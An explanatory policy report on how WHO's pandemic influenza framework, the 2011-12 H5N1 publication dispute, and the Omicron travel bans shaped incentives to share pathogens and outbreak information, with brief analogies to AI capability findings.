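WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* (2026) reports more than 100 signed SMTA2 contracts, most of them with research institutions that need not provide anything. Only the contracts with manufacturers matter for vaccine supply. WHO reported in February 2026 that it had 19 of these, after signing eight agreements in 2025. It reviews them at least every four years and sometimes replaces them, so a new agreement does not always add a new company.

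Together, the contracts secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, a share WHO puts at more than 900 million doses. They also include up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits. On an older page, WHO described the vaccine promised at that time as about four times the amount available during the 2009 pandemic, presumably meaning available to WHO.

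If each person needed two doses, 900 million doses would protect 450 million people, or about one in 18 worldwide. The two WHO figures also imply a forecast that factories will make about 8 billion doses in total. If they make half as many, WHO's share halves too. That share includes an unknown number of doses that WHO has only the right to buy.

None of this vaccine exists yet. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls it a virtual stockpile, which would exist only in a flu pandemic. COVID-19 did not test the arrangement, because the Framework does not cover coronaviruses. In a flu pandemic, a company might face pressure from its own government to supply that country first. The government is not a party to the contract, and arbitration against the company could easily outlast the shortage.

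The countries that supplied the virus are not parties to SMTA2 either. In *Access by design, benefits if convenient*, Rourke (2019) concluded that the contracts reliably give WHO and companies access to viruses but may fail to deliver benefits to the countries that provide them. Those countries would have to rely on WHO to enforce the promises. They would also have no special claim to the vaccine, because WHO is supposed to distribute it according to risk and need, with priority for developing countries, especially those with confirmed cases.

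Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, was more pessimistic, judging before the agreements of 2025 that WHO had consistently failed to get sufficient commitments from industry. Indonesia had no claim at all in 2006, so eleven per cent is an improvement, but it would leave most people in poorer countries waiting for vaccine from elsewhere.

*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (Huvos, 2026) reports that the partnership contribution has strengthened laboratories, drug regulators and pandemic planning in 86 countries. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits this support with helping Egypt become the first African country to reach a WHO standard for regulating both medicines and vaccines. WHO chose which testimonials to publish, and Huvos acknowledges that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources. Still, countries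 receive this help every year and don't have to wait for a disaster to find out whether a company will keep its promise.

### Seasonal flu, other diseases and genetic sequences

The Framework excludes seasonal flu, although the same network handles seasonal and pandemic viruses and companies pay according to their seasonal sales. It also excludes every other disease, so a country with a dangerous new coronavirus has no standing contract and may have to negotiate each transfer separately under the biodiversity treaties that Indonesia invoked. Rourke considers this far too slow for an epidemic.

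The agreement has a different gap in how it handles genetic sequence data. A sequence is the order of the chemical units in a virus's genes, which a laboratory can store as a text file. The negotiators agreed that laboratories in the network should quickly share sequences with one another and with the country of origin. But some governments were sensitive about publication, and the negotiators left the remaining questions to WHO's director-general and expert advisers.

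The contracts apply only to physical material. A company has to sign SMTA2 if it receives a tube of RNA from an H5N1 virus, but not if it downloads the same genes from a public database and has a laboratory build them. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as Hampton notes, researchers published the virus's genome, and others began developing vaccines and tests from it before they could get samples.

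For now, the gap has limited consequences for flu. The major flu vaccine manufacturers had all signed by the time Hampton wrote, and their promises hold even if they later work entirely from sequences. The danger comes from new companies that never need a sample. In 2019 the Assembly closed a related gap by amending SMTA2 to cover some indirect uses of the physical material, according to the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*. The amendment did not bring sequences under the contract.

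A 2016 review of the Framework recommended treating sequences like samples. Opponents objected that a file is easy to copy and alter, so nobody has found a reliable way to trace who uses it. They also objected that scientists who open a sequence, whether out of curiosity or to design a vaccine, may not know at the time what will come of it. Researchers also fear that contracts would slow the open exchange they depend on in an emergency.

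Some countries have set their own rules. Brazil's 2015 law on genetic resources covers information about the genetic origin of species, including microbes. *When science meets sovereignty*, a 2026 article on sequence data, finds that more states are claiming control over such data while there are no agreed international rules. Hampton warns that companies will respond by looking for the country with the loosest requirements. She would stop trading access for benefits and treat rapid access and vaccine supply as separate problems.

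That would remove the gap, but it would take away the leverage that got companies to negotiate. Governments could instead attach the obligation to sales of the finished vaccine, which are much easier to observe than downloads. The partnership contribution already works roughly this way. The distinction matters for AI because a dangerous-capability finding is mostly information, like a sequence, and a contract triggered by the delivery of a physical object would not cover it.

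### Did the deal reward withholding?

Rourke argues that the Framework made the underlying problem worse. It repeats the 2007 resolution's wording on states' sovereign right over their biological resources, and she reads this as implicitly accepting that states have such rights over every pathogen. A country with a frightening new virus could conclude that it would do best to restrict access and bargain. The virus's bargaining value would be highest during an emergency, when delay kills the most people. Rourke thinks the dispute with Indonesia may have been WHO's only chance to seek an exemption for health emergencies.

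She points to several later disputes:

- **MERS, from 2012.** A doctor in Saudi Arabia sent a sample of a new coronavirus to a Dutch laboratory, apparently without the health ministry's consent. The laboratory and the doctor applied for a patent on its genetic sequence. Saudi Arabia protested, and foreign scientists complained in turn that it was withholding samples.
- **Ebola, 2014 to 2016.** Foreign teams took samples home from West Africa. Countries in the region later declared that the samples were their property and that nobody should destroy them without permission.
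- **Zika, 2016.** Brazil's new law left scientists unsure whether they could legally send samples abroad. The virus then reached Puerto Rico, where US researchers could collect their own, and negotiations with Brazil became redundant, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.
- **H7N9 bird flu, 2018.** *The New York Times* reported that China had withheld samples from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for more than a year.

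These cases support only part of Rourke's argument. The first three involved diseases outside the Framework, and the MERS and Ebola disputes began because foreigners had taken samples without clear permission. Brazil was applying a law it had passed to implement the biodiversity convention. The claim to sovereignty also predated 2011. The Framework probably strengthened an existing norm, but it is hard to say how much withholding would have happened without it.

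H7N9 is the most damaging example because the Framework clearly covered that virus, and China could still disregard the agreement without legal consequences. Rourke therefore calls it "a political salve for a legal problem".

The Framework's defenders reply that it gave developing countries a reason to return to a system they had stopped trusting. Huvos calls it the world's "first and only functioning" arrangement of its kind for public health. WHO says the network now processes more than 12 million samples a year, but that total includes seasonal flu, so it is weak evidence of whether countries share the more dangerous viruses. But Indonesia is working with the network again, and its staff attended a WHO laboratory course that grew out of the SMTA2 contracts. Without the Framework, governments that had asserted their rights would probably have had to negotiate over each pandemic flu virus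 separately.

The invented figures from the Indonesian example help explain why the Framework could satisfy a country like Indonesia without stopping China. Foreign analysis of a virus was worth 10 to the source country and guaranteed vaccine was worth 50, while a country that openly refused to share lost 5. Under the Framework, a country that shares gets 60. A country that refuses still has a claim to vaccine based on need, so it gets 45 if manufacturers can make the vaccine from another country's virus. Sharing is better by 15, the same difference as without the Framework, when sharing was worth 10 and refusing −5. The promise of vaccine makes the country better off and removes its main grievance, but it doesn't increase what the country loses by refusing, because WHO does not make the vaccine conditional on sharing.

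A government could strengthen that incentive by denying vaccine to countries that withhold samples, but this would punish their citizens and might prolong the outbreak for everyone. Rourke considers legal sanctions instead, but expects many governments to reject them. She also rules out a simple exemption for emergencies because it would ignore poorer countries' demands for a fair share. Despite her criticism of the Framework, she concludes that another multilateral agreement trading access for benefits may be the only option left.

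## The bird flu transmission papers of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011, four months after governments adopted the PIP Framework, a Dutch virologist told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A second team, working in the United States and Japan, had reached a similar result. Flu spreads in ferrets much as it does in people, so the experiments suggested that H5N1 could one day cause a human pandemic. Indonesia's dispute with the WHO had been about samples, but now scientists and governments had to decide who should see the details of two unpublished papers.

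Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the first team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the second. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. In 2006, an NIH panel had called for research on whether bird flu could evolve to spread between people. The panel looked closely at laboratory safety, but *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, in Scientific American, quotes one member as saying that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

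Both papers identified genetic changes associated with the virus's new ability to spread. A laboratory that knows these changes can look for them in viruses from poultry and patients and get early warning of a pandemic. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic could also try to reproduce them. The changes were therefore both the most useful and the most dangerous part of the finding, like the list of software faults in the Heron example.

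### The advice to redact

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. This independent committee advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. Scientists and journals do not have to follow its advice. In 2005 it had reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus and recommended publishing both in full.

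This time, in November 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never recommended such a restriction before. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board wrote that the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. One member, Arturo Casadevall, had been uneasy about redaction until he concluded that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Another, Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were public.

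The board also worried about accidents, because it feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. In comments that *Nature* published in January 2012, Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester estimated how small risks add up across 42 laboratories that already handled comparable pathogens. If each had a 1 per cent chance of an escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year was 34 per cent. The estimate is rough, because their 1 per cent came from only three known escapes, all of the SARS virus.

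*Nature* and *Science*, which were considering the papers, agreed in principle to redact them as the board advised. They would do so only if the US government created a system for giving the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them.

### The plan to share on a need-to-know basis

Under the plan, the public would read the redacted papers and approved people would receive the rest. The US government began to design the system, which raised the question of why one country should choose the recipients. Fouchier, Osterhaus and Steinbruner (2012) gave two versions of this objection in the same set of comments, *The fight over flu*. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus noted that most human deaths from H5N1 had occurred in Asia and the Middle East. They asked whether an American board would also decide which foreign scientists and officials could see the results.

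John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, wanted the WHO to run the system instead. An international committee would approve research on the most dangerous pathogens, choose who could read the details and hold those readers responsible for how they used the information. They might see the papers only on a screen, while a database recorded who had read them. He warned that security officials would vet scientists by citizenship and tend to exclude countries where terrorists had found refuge. Some of those countries had human cases of H5N1 and were among the places where a pandemic was most likely to begin.

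Steinbruner's model was the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. Fidler (2012), in *Risky Research and Human Health*, saw a serious difficulty in applying it to flu. Smallpox no longer exists in nature and very few laboratories hold the virus, whereas flu circulates in animals and people and is studied in laboratories all over the world. Fidler also found few binding international rules on this kind of research. The treaty against biological weapons did not cover work with a peaceful purpose, and the International Health Regulations did not regulate research.

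The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss what to do. They included both lead researchers, editors from the two journals, the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They concluded that nobody could set up a need-to-know system quickly enough, for several reasons:

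- **Choosing the recipients.** The participants had no agreed test of who needed the information and no organisation with the authority to apply one. Governments would first have to agree on access, security and legal liability.
- **Holding the data.** The information had to reach many kinds of laboratory in many countries, each under its own laws. NIH director Francis Collins later told the NSABB that export controls and freedom-of-information laws abroad would prevent a quick solution. The second kind of law could oblige a public laboratory to release what it had promised to keep secret.
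- **Stopping leaks.** The meeting saw no realistic way to keep the details confidential among so many people. Because the experiments used familiar techniques, a knowledgeable scientist could also work out much of what the journals had removed. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert quoted by Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, added that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

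A leak becomes more likely as more people receive the details, and better security can reduce that risk but not eliminate it. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and about 63 per cent with a hundred. A small group could keep the secret for longer, but it would leave out many of the laboratories that look for dangerous new viruses. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a Hong Kong microbiologist who supported redaction, wanted the director of every laboratory in the WHO influenza network to learn the key mutations after signing a confidentiality agreement. That would have preserved most of the benefit for surveillance, but a very large group would have had to keep the secret.

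The participants agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers, although a need-to-know system might be necessary in future. Most preferred to publish in full after a delay, during which the WHO would explain the research to the public and experts would review its safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the US infectious disease institute, did not support full publication. The participants also extended the 60-day pause in this kind of experiment that the researchers had begun in January.

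Most of the participants were flu researchers, and two were the lead researchers themselves. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, objected that society should decide how much safety is enough, and that these experts had a stake in the answer. Their stake is a good reason to discount their judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks. It matters less for their practical objections, because people who wanted a need-to-know system could not make one work either. In November 2012, the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) acknowledged that no such system existed. A government could still only allow open publication or impose a severe restriction such as classification.

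### The board changes its mind

At the NIH's request, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier had by then made clear that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, which some earlier readers had not understood. The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature and received a classified security briefing. Collins's account of the legal obstacles had effectively ruled out redaction, so the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

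The NSABB voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved a less virulent virus, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific clarification. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers did not provide enough information for near-term misuse, and that the mutation data might help laboratories assess viruses in birds and people. It also feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority believed that Fouchier's paper could directly help someone make a dangerous virus. It doubted the promised benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

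Some members distrusted the process. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data that other scientists had not reviewed. Osterholm complained in a letter that the presentations were one-sided in favour of publication. The board's director at the NIH, Amy Patterson, disagreed. Collins and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

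The supporters of redaction were right to give special weight to the risk of releasing too much, because the board could release withheld details later but could not take back published ones. Yuen also argued that even imperfect secrecy would allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. But that time would probably have been short, because the techniques were familiar and copies were already circulating.

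Supporters of publication were right that surveillance laboratories could not use information they did not have. The need looked more urgent after the Geneva meeting, when a *Nature* editorial summarised by KFF reported that some viruses already circulating in birds carried some of the mutations. But the minority's doubts about surveillance were reasonable, and the failure of one hurried scheme did not show that openness was safe. According to Keim, even the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy about how dangerous his virus was.

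Much of the difficulty came from considering so late who should receive the results. The NIH could have asked this before it funded the experiments, when there was nothing to leak. On 29 March 2012, the US government released a policy that required its agencies to look for risks of misuse in the research they funded. In its November draft, the NSABB also suggested when to consider limits on sharing flu research results. The main conditions were that the research had produced a virus capable of substantial harm, that the harm could come soon, that countermeasures were inadequate, and that misuse would take little further information or skill. The board left it to judgement whether a finding had to meet all four.

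### Did the source countries' claims matter?

Fouchier's team had used a virus from Indonesia, and Kawaoka's one from Vietnam. Both countries had a claim based on reciprocity as well as need, because they had supplied viruses to the network and the United States now proposed to control what scientists had learned from them.

The WHO raised this issue almost at once, warning on 30 December 2011 that the research must not undermine the PIP Framework. It put the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on equal footing" and reminded scientists of their new duty to collaborate with colleagues in the country of origin. But it acknowledged that the two teams had received their viruses before negotiations on the Framework began, and it did not accuse them of breaking the rules. Jordans (2011), in *WHO*, reported the concern of the WHO's flu chief, Keiji Fukuda, that perceived censorship could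 harm the agreement.

At the Geneva meeting, the participants traced how the viruses had travelled from their countries of origin and reviewed the agreements on using them. They agreed that future projects should involve the source countries, but their report does not mention Indonesia. They rejected redaction because of practical obstacles and the urgency of public health needs. Sandman thought the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement would incline the group against restrictions. That is plausible, but the report does not show that this wish decided the outcome.

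The evidence from Washington is stronger. Collins told the NSABB in March that selective release could jeopardise the PIP Framework. Scientific American added that officials in countries such as Indonesia understood a decision to redact as a decision to withhold. The board's majority then cited the risk that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information. The board had a similar concern in December, when Keim told AFP (2011) that it was very worried about how the world would perceive its advice, but it had still voted unanimously to redact. The PIP Framework probably had some influence on the reversal, but the new data and the lack of a workable system explain more of it. Neither the board nor the Geneva meeting gave the Indonesian origin of Fouchier's virus as a reason to publish.

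Nobody settled whether a country that supplies a virus has a right to dangerous knowledge gained from studying it. Fidler had asked in January how the Framework's rules on benefits would apply to such research, since people who feared publication might also fear sharing the results with other governments. Full publication made an answer unnecessary because it gave the details to everyone, including Indonesia and Vietnam.

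### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government had meanwhile decided that Fouchier could not send his paper abroad without permission. EU rules require a licence to export certain technology that could help make weapons, but exempt basic scientific research. On 7 March 2012, the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed a permit, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. *Science* is an American journal, so submitting the manuscript counted as an export.

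Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A government spokeswoman said this could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He eventually applied, and the government consulted international experts on 23 April and announced four days later that it would grant the licence. In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a record from the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the state secretary cited the NSABB's favourable advice as one consideration.

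Erasmus Medical Center then sued over the principle. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem upheld the licence requirement, reasoning that publication without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, according to Dutch News' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in July 2015. The appeal court did not decide whether the exemption for basic research covered Fouchier's work, and the government told parliament that its export control system remained in place.

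Export law, which governments can also apply to AI models, covers private transfers as well as publication. Under the government's position, Fouchier would also have needed a licence to send his full results only to a laboratory in Jakarta. A need-to-know system would have required licences for recipients across the world, while publication in *Science* required only one.

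## South Africa reports Omicron and is met with travel bans

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO that its scientists had discovered a new COVID-19 variant. Two days later, the WHO named it Omicron, and Britain and Canada restricted travel from southern Africa. Many other governments soon did the same. Unlike Indonesia, which had withheld viruses because it wanted a share of the vaccines, South Africa shared its finding almost at once, and the travel restrictions left it worse off.

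### From detection to travel bans

In mid-November, COVID-19 cases began to rise quickly in Gauteng, the province containing Johannesburg and Pretoria. A common laboratory test also failed to detect one of the virus's genes in many positive samples, which suggested that the gene had changed. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes how laboratories in South Africa and Botswana found the explanation, a new variant, at about the same time.

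| November 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 | A private South African laboratory notices the unusual test results |
| 19 | Genetic sequencing of eight samples from Gauteng reveals a new variant |
| 22 | Scientists in Botswana report four unusual sequences to their health ministry |
| 23 | The Botswana sequences appear on GISAID, an international database |
| 24 | South Africa notifies the WHO |
| 26 | The WHO declares Omicron a "variant of concern"; Britain and Canada restrict travel |
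| 27 | England confirms its first case; South Africa protests against the bans |

By 28 November, 56 countries had travel measures in place to delay the variant, according to a WHO count reported by Ukrainian News. BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021) noted that some governments had acted less than a day after South Africa confirmed the discovery.

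South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. "Excellent science should be applauded and not punished," it said in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (DIRCO, 2021). The ministry pointed out that other countries had not faced the same reaction when they detected new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa. The foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, accepted that governments had a right to take precautions, but her immediate concern was the damage to families, tourism and business.

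The first country to detect a variant is not necessarily where it began. Botswana's first sequenced cases were four foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission, and Viana and colleagues cautioned that their reconstruction of Omicron's spread did not prove that it came from Gauteng. Two days after South Africa's announcement, Belgium identified the variant in a traveller who had returned from Egypt through Turkey, according to a critique by South African scientists published by SAMRC, the country's medical research council.

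### What the bans achieved

The British government wanted to slow Omicron's spread while it offered more vaccinations to people at risk. The variant carried more than 30 mutations in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and scientists expected these to weaken the protection from antibodies. Nobody yet knew how severe the illness would be.

Even a ban that stops only some infected travellers can delay an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every three days, roughly the rate Viana and colleagues estimated for Gauteng, keeping out half of all infected travellers delays the epidemic by about three days. Keeping out nine-tenths delays it by about ten, which could matter during a vaccination campaign. But the ban achieves this delay only if it covers the countries that infected people are coming from, and if few of them have already arrived.

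Neither condition held in England. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023) compared 115,622 viral genomes to estimate when each chain of infection entered the country. It found at least 6,455 separate arrivals, but the eight largest chains accounted for more than 60 per cent of the English genomes in the study. Six of those eight had arrived before the restrictions began on 26 November. Arrivals kept growing during the ban, and a rising share came from countries it did not cover. The study did not estimate how many infections the ban prevented, so the ban may still have briefly delayed the spread.

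The Canadian evidence is more direct. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) judged the Omicron restrictions "largely ineffective". Southern Africa's share of the chains of infection entering Canada fell from 3 to 1 per cent, but the United States was by far the largest source and its contribution grew.

An earlier Canadian ban worked much better. When Canada suspended flights from India in April 2021, India was the source of about 95 per cent of the Delta variant's chains of infection in Canada, and that share fell to 25 per cent during the ban. McLaughlin and colleagues estimated that Canada's restrictions against all variants averted at most about 970,000 cases, mostly through the India ban. Iraq's restrictions did not delay Delta, according to *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel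 restrictions*, partly because the variant also came through neighbouring countries.

The bans on southern Africa therefore probably achieved little, but governments could not have been sure of that on 26 November, when only four countries had uploaded Omicron sequences to GISAID. Keeping the bans was harder to defend. Britain kept its restrictions until 15 December, and by the next day 87 countries had detected the variant.

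*The End of the Beginning*, an article on pandemic research, describes severe social and economic consequences in southern Africa, especially for tourism, but gives no figures. The SARS outbreak gives an idea of the possible scale. Hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during it, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Some of those guests would have stayed away without official restrictions, so it is hard to say how much of such a loss a ban causes.

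### Why the first country to report bears the loss

Every country can use a warning about a new variant, but the travel bans fall on the country that reports it. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* explains that South Africa's early data helped the WHO and other governments prepare for Omicron and adapt their public health measures. In its travel advice, the WHO (2021) commended South Africa and Botswana and warned that blanket bans could discourage countries from sharing data. IATA (2021), the airlines' trade association, quoted this warning in its own campaign against the bans.

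Governments might all be better off if they promised in advance not to overreact, but *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that they cannot make the promise credible. A government that hears of a frightening outbreak abroad has an immediate reason to close its border, and most of the damage to future reporting will fall on others. A country that discovers an outbreak can foresee this and may decide not to report it.

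Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) call the trade and travel restrictions that follow a report "reporting sanctions", and point out that they discourage countries from looking for outbreaks as well as from disclosing them. A country without South Africa's laboratories might have avoided the bans until somebody else found the variant. AI developers have a similar reason not to test too thoroughly if a finding can lead to a model's suspension, as one did in June 2026.

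South Africa notified the WHO five days after its first sequencing results. China was much slower to confirm the SARS outbreak, as *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) recounts. The WHO picked up an early alert about an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002, but the Chinese government dismissed its request for information. The government confirmed the outbreak only after a second formal request in February, and the WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March 2003, fifteen weeks after the early alert.

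### Do expected penalties reduce reporting?

Two changes in meningitis policy let researchers compare the effects of penalising and rewarding countries for reporting cases. In 1988, after an outbreak at the previous year's Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring all pilgrims to be vaccinated. Its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where meningitis was common, so an African government that reported cases risked causing trouble for its pilgrims. The vaccine had cost $55 in 1987, more than many pilgrims could afford. In 1996, a new international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed an epidemic threshold.

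*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi requirement, the share of countries reporting cases fell by 5 percentage points a year, or between two and three countries, relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine became available, the share rose by about 6 points a year relative to the same trend.

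Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison because reporting might have changed for reasons unrelated to meningitis. The estimated effect of the penalty then shrank to 3.4 points a year and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimated effect of the reward was 6.6 points and remained significant.

The pattern across countries makes concealment a plausible explanation. Reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", the group of 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. A government outside the belt could credibly claim to have no cases. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine, which complicates the evidence for the reward. But better methods should have helped most inside the belt, and reporting rose more outside it.

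Ge studied a different change. Before the International Health Regulations were revised, the WHO could announce an outbreak only if the affected country confirmed it. The revised rules let the WHO share information from other sources when the risk is serious enough. Ge reasoned that this would matter most to countries that expected harsh travel bans, because hiding an outbreak would no longer reliably protect them.

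To test the idea, Ge counted the WHO's outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and used voting in the UN General Assembly to measure each country's political distance from the United States. Ge had found that, during COVID-19, governments imposed stricter travel bans on countries they were politically at odds with.

After the reform, reporting by countries distant from the United States rose relative to reporting by countries close to it. In the simplest version of the analysis, each extra point of distance went with an additional increase of about 8 per cent in yearly notices plus one. (Ge added one because about three-quarters of the yearly counts were zero.) In a version that allowed for each country's own trend, the figure was about 38 per cent. When Ge fixed each country's distance at its pre-reform level, the effect was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level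 in two of the four versions.

The direction of Ge's result is more convincing than its size. The result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, which suggests that the increase in notices didn't come only from the WHO publishing more without governments' help. But Ge dates the reform from 2005, two years before it took legal effect, so some of the change may be a response to SARS.

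Both studies support the view that governments weigh the consequences before they report. Neither measured how long governments waited, so they do not show how much the fear of a travel ban delays reporting.

### What the International Health Regulations promise

The regulations require a country to notify the WHO of any event that might become an international emergency. In return, other countries should avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Governments have tried to combine early notice of disease with limits on measures that harm trade since the first international sanitary conference in 1851, according to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*.

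Article 43 of the regulations sets out that protection. A government may go beyond the WHO's advice, but it must base its measures on scientific principles and the available evidence. The measures must also be no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. If a government refuses entry to travellers for more than 24 hours, it generally has to give the WHO its reasons, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider.

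The WHO cannot order a government to lift a ban, however, and the regulations do not entitle the reporting country to compensation. Both governments must consent to arbitration. Even a successful challenge would probably come too late, since Canada's restrictions lasted 22 days and Britain's less than three weeks. Governments can also dispute what the evidence supports under Article 43, especially in the first days of an outbreak, when there is little evidence.

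Close to a quarter of governments had already imposed barriers against the WHO's recommendations during the 2009 flu pandemic, and again during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to *Provoking Barriers*. Worsnop argues that declaring an international emergency can make matters worse if governments face no greater consequences for ignoring the accompanying advice. The WHO's guidance on travel during emergencies has also been unclear and inconsistent, according to a review cited by Ge.

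The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations did more to expose countries that hide outbreaks than to protect those that report them. In Ge's theoretical model, giving the WHO stronger powers leads isolated countries to report outbreaks, but those countries then face severe bans and get little help.

### Compensation and benefit-sharing

South Africa was protesting a penalty, whereas Indonesia had demanded a share in a benefit. In its statement, South Africa asked governments to reconsider the bans and did not request vaccine or money. Compensation for such a penalty would depend on what the reporting country lost, while a share in a benefit depends on what others gain, so a country could have a claim to either without the other.

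Southern Africa also had a grievance like Indonesia's. *The End of the Beginning* reports that companies used shared genetic data to develop vaccines adapted to Omicron, but patients in the region were often the last to get them. The region would have needed separate remedies for the late vaccines and for losses from the travel bans, such as cancelled hotel bookings.

An invented example shows how the two remedies affect a government's decision to report. Suppose reporting an outbreak brings foreign medical help worth 10 units and travel bans that do 40 units of harm. If the government hides the outbreak and others discover it, the country suffers the bans anyway, gets no help and loses another 5 units through damaged trust.

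| Arrangement | It reports | It hides the outbreak and nobody finds out | It hides the outbreak and others find out | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −30 | 0 | −45 | 67% |
| Other countries impose bans half as costly | −10 | 0 | −25 | 40% |
| A fund pays 20 to countries that report | −10 | 0 | −45 | 22% |
| Every country gets vaccine worth 50 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 67% |
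| Only countries that report get the vaccine | 20 | 0 | −45 | 0% |

As with the PIP Framework, giving vaccine to every country does not change a government's reason for withholding a report. Reserving it for countries that report would encourage reporting, but it would deny vaccine to people whose government kept silent.

A compensation fund avoids that problem but needs money, and the WHO has little it can spend freely. The governments that impose bans could pay into the fund in proportion to the damage they cause. This would give them a reason to keep their bans narrow and short, but they might resist joining a scheme that charged them for protecting their own citizens.

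## The unfinished pandemic agreement, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that governments began negotiating during COVID-19. Its Article 12 extends the PIP Framework's exchange of viruses for vaccines to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Unlike the Framework's contracts, it covers genetic sequences as well as samples. But governments left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). They missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the agreement cannot take effect until they finish it.

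### What Article 12 promises

Article 12, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces in full, commits governments to the rapid sharing of pathogens and sequences and, "on an equal footing", to the fair sharing of benefits. The largest benefit applies in a pandemic emergency, the WHO's highest level of alert. Each participating manufacturer must then give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests it makes against the pathogen, as it makes them. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility depending on the manufacturer's type and capacity.

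Alder, the fictional manufacturer that made 200 million doses in the flu example, would have to donate at least 20 million of them and would normally reserve another 20 million for the WHO to buy. Under the PIP Framework, it could license its technology and donate nothing. Article 12 also mentions licences, annual payments, and help with training and research, but these would be in addition to the donation.

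The promise covers only companies that sign a contract with the WHO. It is also much weaker in a public health emergency of international concern, a lower level of alert, for which the annex need only include "options" for access to vaccines and medicines. The WHO declared such an emergency over an Ebola outbreak on 17 May 2026 (The Independent Panel, *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait*, 2026). The 20 per cent share would not have applied to that outbreak even if the annex had been finished.

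### Why the agreement cannot open for signature

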